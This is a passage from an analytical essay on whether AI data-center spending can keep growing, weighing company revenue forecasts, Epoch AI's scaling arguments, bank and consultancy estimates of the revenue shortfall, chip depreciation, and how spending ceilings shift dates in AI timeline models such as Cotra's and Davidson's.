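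B is sensitive to the spending assumed for 2027, the last year. No company had issued formal guidance for that year, and the economists' estimate of $1,090 billion makes up 44 percent of the total. If the five companies repeated their 2026 spending of $755 billion in 2027, B would fall to 2.4, which is still a very large gain.

Wachter and Wachter consider the objection that investors can be wrong together. Managers can all be too optimistic, as they were when they laid too much optical fiber in the 1990s. They can also overinvest even if they are right about the technology, if each expects to win a market that only one or two can win. To test this second case, the economists redid the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the sole survivor. The results run from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so each company is betting on at least a doubling, but those bets can't all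 succeed if only one company survives. The economists also note that cautious managers may invest less than their beliefs justify, which would bias the results in the other direction.

The argument is circular as evidence that the revenue will come, because it derives the expected gain from the spending that the gain is supposed to justify. It does show how much people who are risking their companies' money, and who have sales data that outsiders lack, must expect to earn. It can't show whether the money can be raised, because the model assumes that financing adjusts without friction.

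### Trillions a year by 2028 or 2029

Heads of AI companies have described even larger sums. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing that year and that the amount was tripling annually. At that rate, it would build 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, about 100 in 2028 and about 300 in 2029. He put the cost of each gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, which implies a yearly cost of $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in 2029. Building 100 gigawatts at today's cost of $38 billion each would take $3.8 trillion up front.

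Amodei finds it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest case he thinks plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and trillions two years later. In that case, "a country of geniuses in a data center" (his phrase for AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners) arrives in 2028. By his numbers, an industry that kept tripling its build-out would owe several times its revenue that year.

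OpenAI projects far less revenue than Amodei's trillions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted that revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). By February 2026 the company was projecting more than $280 billion for 2030 (Fortune, 2026), about a seventh of $2 trillion. OpenAI has since grown faster than it planned, so the projection may be low.

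Amodei does not buy computing as though he were sure of such revenue. Anthropic began 2026 with annualized revenue of about $10 billion after growing tenfold a year, and two more such years would take it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Because data centers take a year or two to build, the company would have had to order $1 trillion a year of computing in advance, perhaps $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He has little doubt about the technology but thinks the large revenue could come one to, at most, five years after it. So he plans for revenue that would support hundreds of billions of dollars of computing and accepts that he may miss some sales.

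### Earning the money before the next bill

Everyone who holds this view assumes that returns will keep arriving before the next round of money is due. An example from Amodei shows how demanding this assumption is. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion in sales and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company is spending $10 billion to train the next model. Sales leave $3 billion after running costs, so the company needs another $7 billion from elsewhere.

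A developer can pay for its next model from sales only if the last one earned enough, after running costs, to cover the next one's training cost. In the example, the last model earned three times its training cost and the next costs ten times as much, so sales fall short. Outside investors can fill the gap for as long as they believe that the next model will also repay its cost. Higher revenue therefore doesn't necessarily reduce a developer's need for cash. When OpenAI raised its five-year revenue forecast by about 27 percent, it also predicted that it would burn $111 billion more through 2030 (Muppidi and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*).

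Annual losses therefore don't refute the view. It would be refuted if a generation of models failed to earn back its training cost, because investors would then have no reason to pay for a larger one. It would also be refuted if computing bills grew faster than revenue for a few years, since the view depends on revenue catching up. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144 percent the quarter before. At that rate revenue still doubles in under six months, as Aschenbrenner assumed, but costs grew a little faster than revenue and the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. One quarter is too little evidence to settle the question, and Anthropic blames expensive short-term computing contracts that it plans to replace.

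The more serious danger is that customers' spending on AI will lag behind what it can do. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its November run-rate would cover the $70 billion, but the other $825 billion depends on revenue it has yet to earn. Amodei gives a range of one to five years for that revenue to arrive, so the view could be right about AI and still wrong about who can afford to build it.

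## The view that spending growth must slow

Some forecasters expect most investors to be as cautious as Amodei, who orders less computing than his own revenue forecast would justify. They expect spending to grow more slowly, not crash, as each increase becomes large relative to the economy and to what investors can afford to lose. In a forecast Advisor Perspectives (2026) published in June, physical constraints "slow and prolong the boom rather than stop it", and the hyperscalers rely more on lenders and shareholders because their own cash may fall short after 2027.

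Epoch AI has made the most detailed case, with one argument about how long investors wait before committing more money and another about how much of the world's computing power the leading labs already use.

### Paying in tenfold steps

Nobody knows what the returns on a huge AI expansion will be, and a wrong guess costs more as the sums grow. An investor who fully trusted the scaling laws might still pay for it all at once. In GATE, an economic model of AI automation, the best amount to invest today is $25 trillion, a result that Epoch AI calls dubious. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so an expansion a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

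Epoch AI therefore expects investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time. They would fund one step, see what the resulting model earns after its release, and then decide on the next. A failed tenfold step would cost about a hundredth as much as a failed thousandfold one.

Lead time, the time between planning a project and releasing the resulting model, grows with the size of the investment. A lab could once rent the chips it needed almost immediately. An investment of $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years to complete, and one of $300 billion would probably take four to five, because the industry would first have to build new chip factories. As a rule of thumb, every tenfold increase in investment adds about a year.

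Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. Reaching $1 trillion requires a 67-fold increase, which takes a little over five years at that pace and so happens around 2030. Longer lead times move the date to around 2035. Average growth over the decade would then be about 1.5-fold a year. (This "trillion dollar cluster" is all of one lab's computing power, whereas Aschenbrenner's is a single installation.)

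The delays add up because a late first step also postpones the second. Suppose the step from $15 billion to $150 billion takes a year longer than the trend implies, and the next tenfold step takes two years longer. A lab needs only about four-fifths of that next step to reach $1 trillion, so the total delay is about 2.6 years and the date is around 2033. Epoch AI's date of 2035 implies nearly twice that delay, so its rule of thumb, read this way, supports a slowdown better than it supports 2035.

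The researchers themselves think each step might add only four months "instead of 8 months", although their main estimate is a year. In the simple calculation above, eight months per step would cause a delay of under two years, and four months a delay of under one. Investors might also learn about returns before a model's release if benchmarks became better at predicting its economic value. Large projects can go faster too, as xAI showed by building the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. A government determined to win could pay to shorten other waits, though there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, but a lab could keep increasing the computing power of its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other uses.

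Investors have not yet paused. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Investors also got a signal from sales sooner than the argument assumes. The combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). But 2026 is only a weak test, because $50 billion is well below the hundreds of billions at which the longest waits should begin.

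### How much share the labs have left to gain

A lab's computing power can grow because the world installs more chips or because the lab gets a larger share of them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's share rises about fourfold. Such gains must end eventually, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates when.

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably had over 1 million. The world had about 16 million in operation if chips start work three months after their sale, or 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI puts the two companies' combined share at 15 to 20 percent. With xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the share is probably still less than half. The estimates are tentative, particularly for Google and Meta, which also use their chips for advertising and other services.

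OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. If the two companies' computing power keeps growing fourfold a year and the world's threefold, their share of the total rises by a third each year.

| Years from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world computing power | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

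Epoch AI rounds the last figure to about 80 percent. A sixth year at the same rates would take the share above 100 percent, so the labs' growth would have to slow to the world's rate, or the world's growth would have to rise to match. If the labs started from 15 percent instead, they would have 63 percent after five years.

Raising the growth of the world's total computing power to fourfold a year, and keeping it there, would be very expensive. Buyers would have to install four times as much new computing power each year as the year before. Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective a year, so spending would have to rise 3.1-fold annually (4 ÷ 1.3). Cost-effectiveness improved faster in 2025, when newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold while hyperscaler capital expenditure rose about 70 percent. At that rate of improvement, spending would have to rise about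 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI says only that it would have to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

| Yearly growth in spending | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2030 as a share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $4 trillion | $8 trillion | 7% |
| 2.5-fold | $1 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $16 trillion | 14% |
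| 3.1-fold | $1 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $29 trillion | 26% |

(The last column assumes world output of about $110 trillion.) Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

The five-year figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the world's computing power triples every year. Even if spending had to grow only 70 percent a year to achieve that, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $4.9 trillion in 2030. If the world's computing power only doubled each year while the two labs kept quadrupling theirs, their share would rise from 20 percent to 100 percent in a little over two years.

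The labs may also struggle to increase their share of the world's capacity that quickly. Other customers hold much of it under long contracts, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

A leading lab could still grow fast through 2027, as AI 2027 requires. The limit on spending growth matters more for Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 and for any scenario in which the decisive systems arrive around then.

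### AI investment as a share of output

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure, the usual figure for AI spending, is a poor measure of the build-out's size relative to any one economy. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adjusts it by adding private companies and firms outside the United States, subtracting the level of spending in 2022, before the boom, and estimating where the projects are. This gives $1 trillion worldwide for 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. Analysts' forecast of $794 billion for the hyperscalers therefore understates worldwide AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates US investment by about the same amount.

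In November, Goldman raised its forecasts of global AI investment to $1.1 trillion for 2026 and $1.8 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

| AI investment as a share of output | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, August forecast | 1.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| World, August forecast | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
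| World, converted from November's dollar totals | about 1.0% | about 1.5% | no figure |

The conversion assumes that world output grows 5 percent in dollars between the two years. By this calculation, AI investment will take a larger share of world output in 2027 than Goldman had expected for 2028 three months earlier.

Another Goldman forecast from November looks higher still, with spending on AI hardware and intellectual property reaching an annualized $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, nearly 4 percent of the American economy, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). It isn't directly comparable with the 2.5 percent, because it is the pace at the end of the year and includes intellectual property. National statistics give a much lower figure. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*,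 found that data center construction, networking equipment and above-trend spending on computers came to about 0.8 percent of American output in the first quarter of 2026.

Past investment booms peaked at very different shares of output, so a share of 3 percent doesn't by itself show that spending must stop growing. Goldman Sachs says that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5 percent of output, which leaves room for growth. According to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok 2026), American telecom investment peaked at 1.2 percent of output in 2000 and housing investment at 6.6 percent in 2005.

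Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reports that analysts' consensus is for hyperscaler capital expenditure to stay at roughly 3 percent of American output from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4 percent in 2025. At a constant share, spending would grow only as fast as the economy. This forecast may partly reflect forecasters' habits, though, since companies' spending plans rose 131 percent between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives.

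The size of the build-out can also slow it more directly, by making borrowing more expensive. Long-term interest rates in developed economies rose by about one percentage point on average between early 2026 and late October. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, attributes part of the rise to government deficits and "AI-linked borrowing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Higher rates raise the cost of new data centers. Hatzius expects AI investment to keep growing but its share of output to rise more slowly over the following year. Goldman's later forecast has the share rising fastest in the first half of 2027.

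### Could AI enlarge the economy that pays for it?

If AI makes the economy much more productive, a sum that looks impossible against today's output could be affordable in 2030. Economists disagree enormously about how large the productivity gain will be. Wachter and Wachter contrast Amodei's expectations with Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. In an American economy of about $32 trillion, that gain is worth roughly $225 billion a year, less than half of what Goldman expects the country to invest in AI in 2026.

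There is little evidence of a large gain so far. According to Lichtenberg, Slok found that revenue per worker and profit margins were rising at the seven biggest technology companies but flat across the rest of the S&P 500. Hatzius still expects the investment to pay off eventually in productivity and profits. The construction adds little to measured output because the United States imports most of the equipment. Reuters reports that Goldman expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to American growth in 2027, or 0.2 points without semiconductors.

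Even a much larger gain would extend fourfold growth only briefly. If investors worldwide were willing to put 5 percent of output into AI, the top of Goldman's historical range, that would be $5.5 trillion a year today, or $8.3 trillion if AI made the world economy 50 percent larger. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year would rise from the first figure to the second in about five months. Output would have to multiply every year to keep up, which is why Epoch AI treats an economic transformation as the condition for continued scaling.

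The better reply is that computing power keeps growing when spending stops growing. Epoch AI sees no reason for a "wall" in 2029, because flat spending still adds chips every year, newer chips do more work per dollar, and companies can keep improving their methods with the computing power they have. Suppose the world's computing power triples in 2027, and spending then stays flat while chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Computing power would grow 1.9-fold in 2028, 1.6-fold in 2029 and 1.5-fold in 2030. Over the three years it would rise about fourfold, allowing for the retirement of four-year-old chips, compared with 27-fold if it kept tripling. The leading labs could grow faster than that for a while by raising their share of the total.

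Fourfold growth would thus take three years instead of about 15 months. That is a large slowdown for a scenario that depends on rapid scaling, but a mild one for the companies that sell AI. The slower growth also requires buyers to keep spending at the 2027 level of more than $1 trillion a year, which they will do only while their existing chips earn enough to justify replacing them.

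## The view that the build-out will outrun its earnings

Skeptics doubt that AI chips will bring in enough revenue from customers to justify replacing them, and they expect lenders and shareholders to stop supplying money once the shortfall becomes clear.

The build-out could outrun its earnings even if AI succeeds as a technology. Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's, warns that revenue can't keep paying for both infrastructure and shareholder returns. He notes that many investors lost money on the internet 25 years ago even though they had judged its economic potential correctly (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*). David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has published estimates of the revenue shortfall since 2023. But in *AI in 2026* (Cahn, 2025), he predicted that people would adopt AI faster in 2026, even as many data centers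 fell behind schedule.

### What a trillion dollars of equipment must earn

Suppose a cloud company buys $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years and wants a 10 percent return. Using the capital recovery factor that Epoch AI applies to a gigawatt, 0.1 / (1 − 1.1^−5) = 0.264, the company needs a payment of $264 billion a year. In the first year, $100 billion of that is the return and $164 billion pays back part of the purchase, which leaves $836 billion outstanding. The return in the second year is therefore only $84 billion, so more of the payment goes toward the purchase, and the balance reaches zero after the fifth year.

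Power and staff cost extra. At Epoch AI's $0.9 billion a year for a $38 billion site, they add about $24 billion.

Customers have to pay much more than $264 billion, because most of them buy AI from a company such as OpenAI, which rents the machines and has other costs. If these sellers spend half their revenue on computing, customers must pay about $530 billion a year. Both sums depend heavily on how long the equipment lasts.

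| Life of the equipment | Yearly payment to the owner | Yearly payment by customers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $402 billion | $804 billion |
| 4 years | $315 billion | $631 billion |
| 5 years | $264 billion | $528 billion |
| 6 years | $230 billion | $459 billion |
| 8 years | $187 billion | $375 billion |

Assuming a five-year life is harsh if the trillion dollars includes buildings. Epoch AI's separate factors for servers and buildings come to about $200 billion a year per trillion dollars.

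Rents look high enough to meet the requirement. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys 26 gigawatts, which would earn $263 billion to $316 billion a year. That roughly covers the $264 billion plus power and staff. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the upper figure that The Information attributes to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, $1 trillion buys only 20 gigawatts, and the equipment would have to last more than six years to meet the requirement. It is harder to tell whether the tenants can keep paying these rents.

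The bill also accumulates, because each year's purchases add to those still in use. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 has the world spending $2.27 trillion from 2024 to 2027. If the equipment lasts five years and sellers spend half their revenue on computing, customers would have to pay $1.2 trillion a year. If chips last four years and the leading company spends 71 percent of its revenue on computing, as Dean assumes, customers would have to pay about $1 trillion. OpenBrain's share of the world's chips implied revenue of only $700 billion to $930 billion for the whole industry in 2027. Revenue that triples every year would close that gap within about six months, though the industry would have bought still more chips by then. The scenario's finances therefore work only while revenue keeps growing at that pace.

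### Published estimates of the shortfall

Cahn's first estimate of the revenue needed to justify AI spending, in September 2023, was $200 billion. He started with Nvidia's chip revenue of $50 billion a year, doubled it because chips are about half the cost of a data center, and doubled it again to give the companies selling AI a 50 percent gross margin. By June 2024 the same formula gave $600 billion, the figure in Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question*. Even after crediting the big technology companies with billions of dollars each in AI revenue that they had not yet reported, he found a shortfall of $500 billion. In July 2026, Fernholz reported in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?* that Cahn's latest estimate was $3 trillion of revenue to justify $1.5 trillion of spending in 2026.

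These figures are lifetime totals, not yearly sums. In a passage that Antoine Buteau quotes, Cahn defined the $200 billion as the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their lifetime. Spread over five years, the $3 trillion becomes $600 billion a year. Cahn leaves out the cost of capital, and a 10 percent return would raise the yearly sum to about $790 billion. The $3 trillion also covers more than the earlier figures. Nvidia's data center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. Applied to that revenue, the original formula would give only $1.4 trillion.

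The consulting firm Bain instead starts from the ratio of investment to revenue. In September 2025, its *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. A year later Bain raised the requirement to about $6 trillion a year by 2031, according to Dina's *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (2026). Bain expects yearly spending of $1.5 trillion by then and assumes that investment takes 25 percent of revenue, as it tends to among cloud providers. Existing kinds of AI product would bring in at most $1.8 trillion, leaving a gap of $4.2 trillion.

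Bain's suggested new sources of revenue fall far short of filling the gap. Chatbots that carry advertising might add $200 billion or more, self-driving vehicles and other industrial automation $400 billion, and robots and simulations $900 billion. About $2.7 trillion would still have to come from products that don't exist yet. But the 25 percent ratio of investment to revenue describes a comfortable, mature business. If investment took half of revenue, the industry would need $3 trillion in revenue, and the gap before counting these new sources would shrink to $1.2 trillion.

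JPMorgan's November 2025 estimate is much lower. J.P. Morgan Asset Management cites it as $650 billion in revenue a year for a 10 percent return, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. The bank's analysts meant revenue "into perpetuity", according to a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) describes a Columbia Business School model of American capacity built by 2032. Dividing each revenue requirement by the investment behind it makes the estimates easier to compare.

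| Estimate | Investment | Revenue needed per year | Revenue per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | about $5 trillion | $650 billion | $0.13 |
| Columbia, October 2026 | nearly $9 trillion | $3.55 trillion | $0.39 |
| Cahn, July 2026, over five years | $1.5 trillion | $600 billion | $0.40 |
| Five-year life, 10 percent return | $1 trillion | $530 billion | $0.53 |
| Bain, September 2026 | $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion | about $6 trillion | $0.92 to $1.20 |

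JPMorgan's figure is probably too low. A 10 percent return on $5 trillion takes $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion for power, staff and new chips. If about $3 trillion of the total is hardware that lasts five years, replacing it costs $600 billion a year. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the bank has since raised its estimate of investment through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion and still considers the spending profitable. Bain's figure is probably too high as a break-even point, for the reason given above. The middle three estimates fall within a fairly narrow range.

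The research firm Gartner made the bleakest recent forecast. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that data center owners need $8.5 trillion in total revenue through 2030 to earn a 12 percent return, while Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion. The forecast is low partly because Gartner assumes that at most 30 percent of customers' AI spending goes to infrastructure. If the share were 50 percent, owners would receive $6 trillion and the gap would fall from $4.9 trillion to $2.5 trillion. The gap also depends on the 2030 cutoff, since chips bought in 2029 and 2030 will keep earning revenue after it. Gartner thinks owners could reach the 12 percent return at the end of 2032 at the earliest, so part of the gap is revenue that would arrive after 2030.

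In November 2025 the bank HSBC projected that OpenAI alone would be $207 billion short of cash by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). This is a funding gap, which investors could fill, rather than a revenue requirement. According to PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*, HSBC's analysts also said they didn't know how far OpenAI could cut its computing commitments if demand or money fell short. OpenAI has since raised its forecasts of revenue and cash burn, so the $207 billion is out of date.

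### How long chips keep their value

The large cloud companies generally depreciate their servers over five to six years, but lenders need to know whether a chip will still earn a good rent in its fifth year.

Cahn thinks chips lose value faster than their owners expect. When he wrote in 2024, Nvidia had announced a successor to the H100 with 2.5 times the performance at a 25 percent higher price, or twice the performance per dollar. He also thinks chip owners have little pricing power. A railroad between two cities has few rivals, but anyone with enough money can rent out chips by the hour, and that competition pushes prices toward the cost of running the chips.

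Dean's four-year equipment life and Cottier's team's 28 percent yearly loss of value both suggest that the equipment loses value quickly. Falling rents also mean that an owner must earn more in the early years, when revenue is hardest to find. If rents on $1 trillion of equipment fell by 28 percent a year, an owner who wanted a 10 percent return over five years would need about $430 billion in rent in the first year and $116 billion in the fifth.

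Dylan Patel, who leads SemiAnalysis, takes the opposite view. In a podcast summarized by 2ooks in 2026, he argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier, because better models produce more valuable output on the same chip. He had seen customers rent H100s for $2.40 an hour on two- to three-year contracts, while the chips cost $1.40 an hour when spread over five years. A fully used chip on a three-year contract would cover all five years of cost before the contract ended.

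Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which supported Patel. But buyers were short of computing power at the time, and shortages end. In July, the newsletter that carried Fernholz's article also summarized a TechCrunch report that supply was broadening and chip prices were falling. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, compares AI developers with mobile networks in 2010, when demand exceeded capacity. He expects AI developers to charge high prices while supply is short but thinks lasting pricing power is unlikely. A life of five or six years looks reasonable for chips bought in 2023. For the far larger purchases of 2026 and 2027, whether that assumption holds depends on whether computing power is still scarce around 2030, after several more years of building.

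### Why a shortfall could stop the money

Low returns matter more because the builders can't pay for everything themselves. Jackson and Liu (2026) found in *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* that the hyperscalers' free cash flow no longer covers the build-out, so it depends on outside funders, who can refuse. Technology companies used to borrow more cheaply than other companies with good credit ratings, but by May 2026 they were paying more than those companies. So far lenders have charged more but kept lending.

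Skeptics expect a harsher response from investors if the promised cash doesn't arrive. Fernholz reports, citing Slok, that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all predict a steep rise in free cash flow in 2028. If that year disappoints, investors will have a specific reason to doubt the next round of investment. Gartner estimates that by the end of 2030 companies could have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure, reducing its value in their accounts. A write-down uses no cash, but it reduces the value of the collateral borrowers can offer. Gartner expects the strain to be greatest at neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI computing and have no older business to support them.

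### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of the build-out object that the estimates hold revenue fixed while the bill grows, which is a good answer to Cahn's early figures. OpenAI's revenue of $3.4 billion in mid-2024 was 0.6 percent of his $600 billion, while the combined run-rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, $105 billion, was 3.5 percent of his $3 trillion. In 2025, Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* called a combined run-rate above $400 billion plausible by the end of the decade, and the two companies are ahead of the pace needed to reach it.

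Revenue growth is a weaker answer to Bain and Gartner, whose estimates already allow for growth, though possibly too little. If the two labs' combined run-rate tripled each year for another two years, it would reach $945 billion in August 2028, more than half of Bain's upper limit for the entire industry's existing products in 2031. Other sellers would still need to earn a large part of the revenue required to cover the $2.9 trillion of AI investment that Goldman forecasts for 2026 and 2027 combined. Customers would have to pay about $1.5 trillion a year for that investment if the assets last five years, or $1.1 trillion if they last eight.

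Some of the growth may also depend on prices that can't last. DSHR's Blog's *Portents Of Doom* (2026) argues that AI companies inflated demand with subsidies they can no longer afford. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, estimates that selling model output to software developers can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with gross margins above 90 percent. That estimate applies to computing power used only for paying customers at current prices, and labs use much of theirs for research. Patel expected Anthropic to need at least 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If it has about that much, its November run-rate would be $16 billion per gigawatt. Rent of $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt would then take 60 to 75 percent of revenue, more than the half used in the required-revenue calculation. When computing takes a larger share of revenue, customers need to pay less to cover the rent, but the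 labs have less left for everything else.

Another objection is that the estimates leave out what AI earns inside advertising and search. It holds for Meta, which may recover the cost of its chips from advertising without selling AI to anyone. The objection is weak for the industry as a whole, because Bain does count advertising in chatbots, at up to about $200 billion a year, and some of that would replace what advertisers already spend on web search.

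Goldman Sachs makes a broader version of the argument. In October 2025 it estimated that AI's productivity gains in the United States would have a present value of $8 trillion to owners of capital, with a range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, as Fortune (2025) reported. That is more than JPMorgan's figure of $5.5 trillion for worldwide investment. But much of the gain would go to shareholders of the companies that use AI, and they have no obligation to share it with the companies that built the data centers.

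The last objection, that the estimates mix AI with other spending, is valid only for calculations that start from the hyperscalers' total capital expenditure. About a quarter of that isn't for AI, and excluding it would cut the requirement by the same share. The objection doesn't apply to Cahn's early figures, which began with Nvidia's sales, or to Gartner's, which count only AI infrastructure. Differences in what forecasters count matter more. Cahn's figure for 2026 is $1.5 trillion and Gartner's is nearly $1 trillion. Using Gartner's would reduce Cahn's $3 trillion requirement to about $2 trillion.

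## Spending growth and ceilings in timeline models

Timeline models estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, so they can show how much the disagreement over spending affects the forecast dates. In most of them, the forecaster chooses a starting sum, a growth rate and usually a spending ceiling as inputs, then calculates when that money will have bought enough computing power.

### From dollars to a date

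Forecasters measure progress toward a date in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computing, effective compute doubles. Tom Davidson set out the usual formula in a report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023:

effective compute in the largest training run = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

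The forecaster also needs a threshold, the effective compute that should be enough to train AI of the required ability. The forecast date is the year when the largest training run crosses it.

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on its largest run today and the threshold is 1,024 times that run's effective compute. Each year, spending doubles, and better chips and algorithms together double the effective compute each dollar buys, so effective compute quadruples. Now suppose investors refuse to pay more than $8 billion for a run.

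| Years from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending without a ceiling, $ billion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | | |
| Effective compute | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | | |
| Spending with an $8 billion ceiling, $ billion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Effective compute | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |

The $8 billion ceiling delays the threshold by two years. A $4 billion ceiling would delay it by three years, and a $50 billion ceiling wouldn't delay it at all, because the lab would cross the threshold before its spending reached the ceiling. In general, the delay in years is log(S/C) / log(g), where S is what the run would have cost without a ceiling, C is the ceiling, and g is the yearly growth in effective compute per dollar. Here that is log(32/8) / log(2) = 2. If effective compute per dollar grew only 1.5-fold a year and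 S/C were still 4, the delay would be 3.4 years.

### Ceilings set by hand

Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known model of this kind in 2020. She estimated the threshold for transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) from biological comparisons, such as the computation a brain performs over a lifetime. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* includes her passages on money and compares her inputs with those of other forecasters.

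Cotra assumed the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and estimated that a company would pay $100 billion for one by 2040. The largest technology companies each had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth about ten times as much. She thought such a company could borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, for a project that might produce transformative AI. The final training run would take a tenth to a half of the project's budget. At that rate of growth, spending doubles about every 2.3 years, and her model uses 2.5.

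Cotra's ceiling on a single training run is 1 percent of the output of the largest national economy, which she expected to grow 3 percent a year. She based it on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7 percent of a year's output over five years, or 0.3 percent a year, and the Apollo program, which cost about 3.6 percent over its four peak years, or 0.9 percent a year. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts their peak years at 0.4 and 0.8 percent, with Apollo's peak equivalent to about $244 billion in today's economy. Cotra therefore allowed one training run to take a slightly larger share of output than Apollo did in its peak year. At the rate she expected spending to grow, it reaches the ceiling only in the mid-2040s.

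Government projects are a questionable guide to what private investors will pay, because Apollo was not meant to earn a return. Goldman puts American AI investment in 2026 at 1.8 percent of output, twice Apollo's peak share. That figure covers a whole industry, though, so it can't be compared directly with Cotra's ceiling, which applies to a single training run.

Davidson kept Cotra's method but let AI speed up research and enlarge the economy before it can do everything. He also expected investors to "wake up" to AI's value, which in his model happens when AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks. Before that, he expected spending on the largest training run to reach about $4 billion in 2030. Afterward, according to his full *Takeoff speeds report*, it grows at a continuously compounded rate of 97 percent a year, or 2.6-fold annually (e^0.97 = 2.6).

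The 97 percent is the sum of 22 percent growth in world spending on computing and 75 percent growth in the share of the world's computing that goes into the largest run. Davidson thinks a single run could realistically use about 10 percent of the world's computing. Once the largest run reaches that share, its cost can grow only as fast as world spending on computing, at the 22 percent rate, or 1.25-fold a year.

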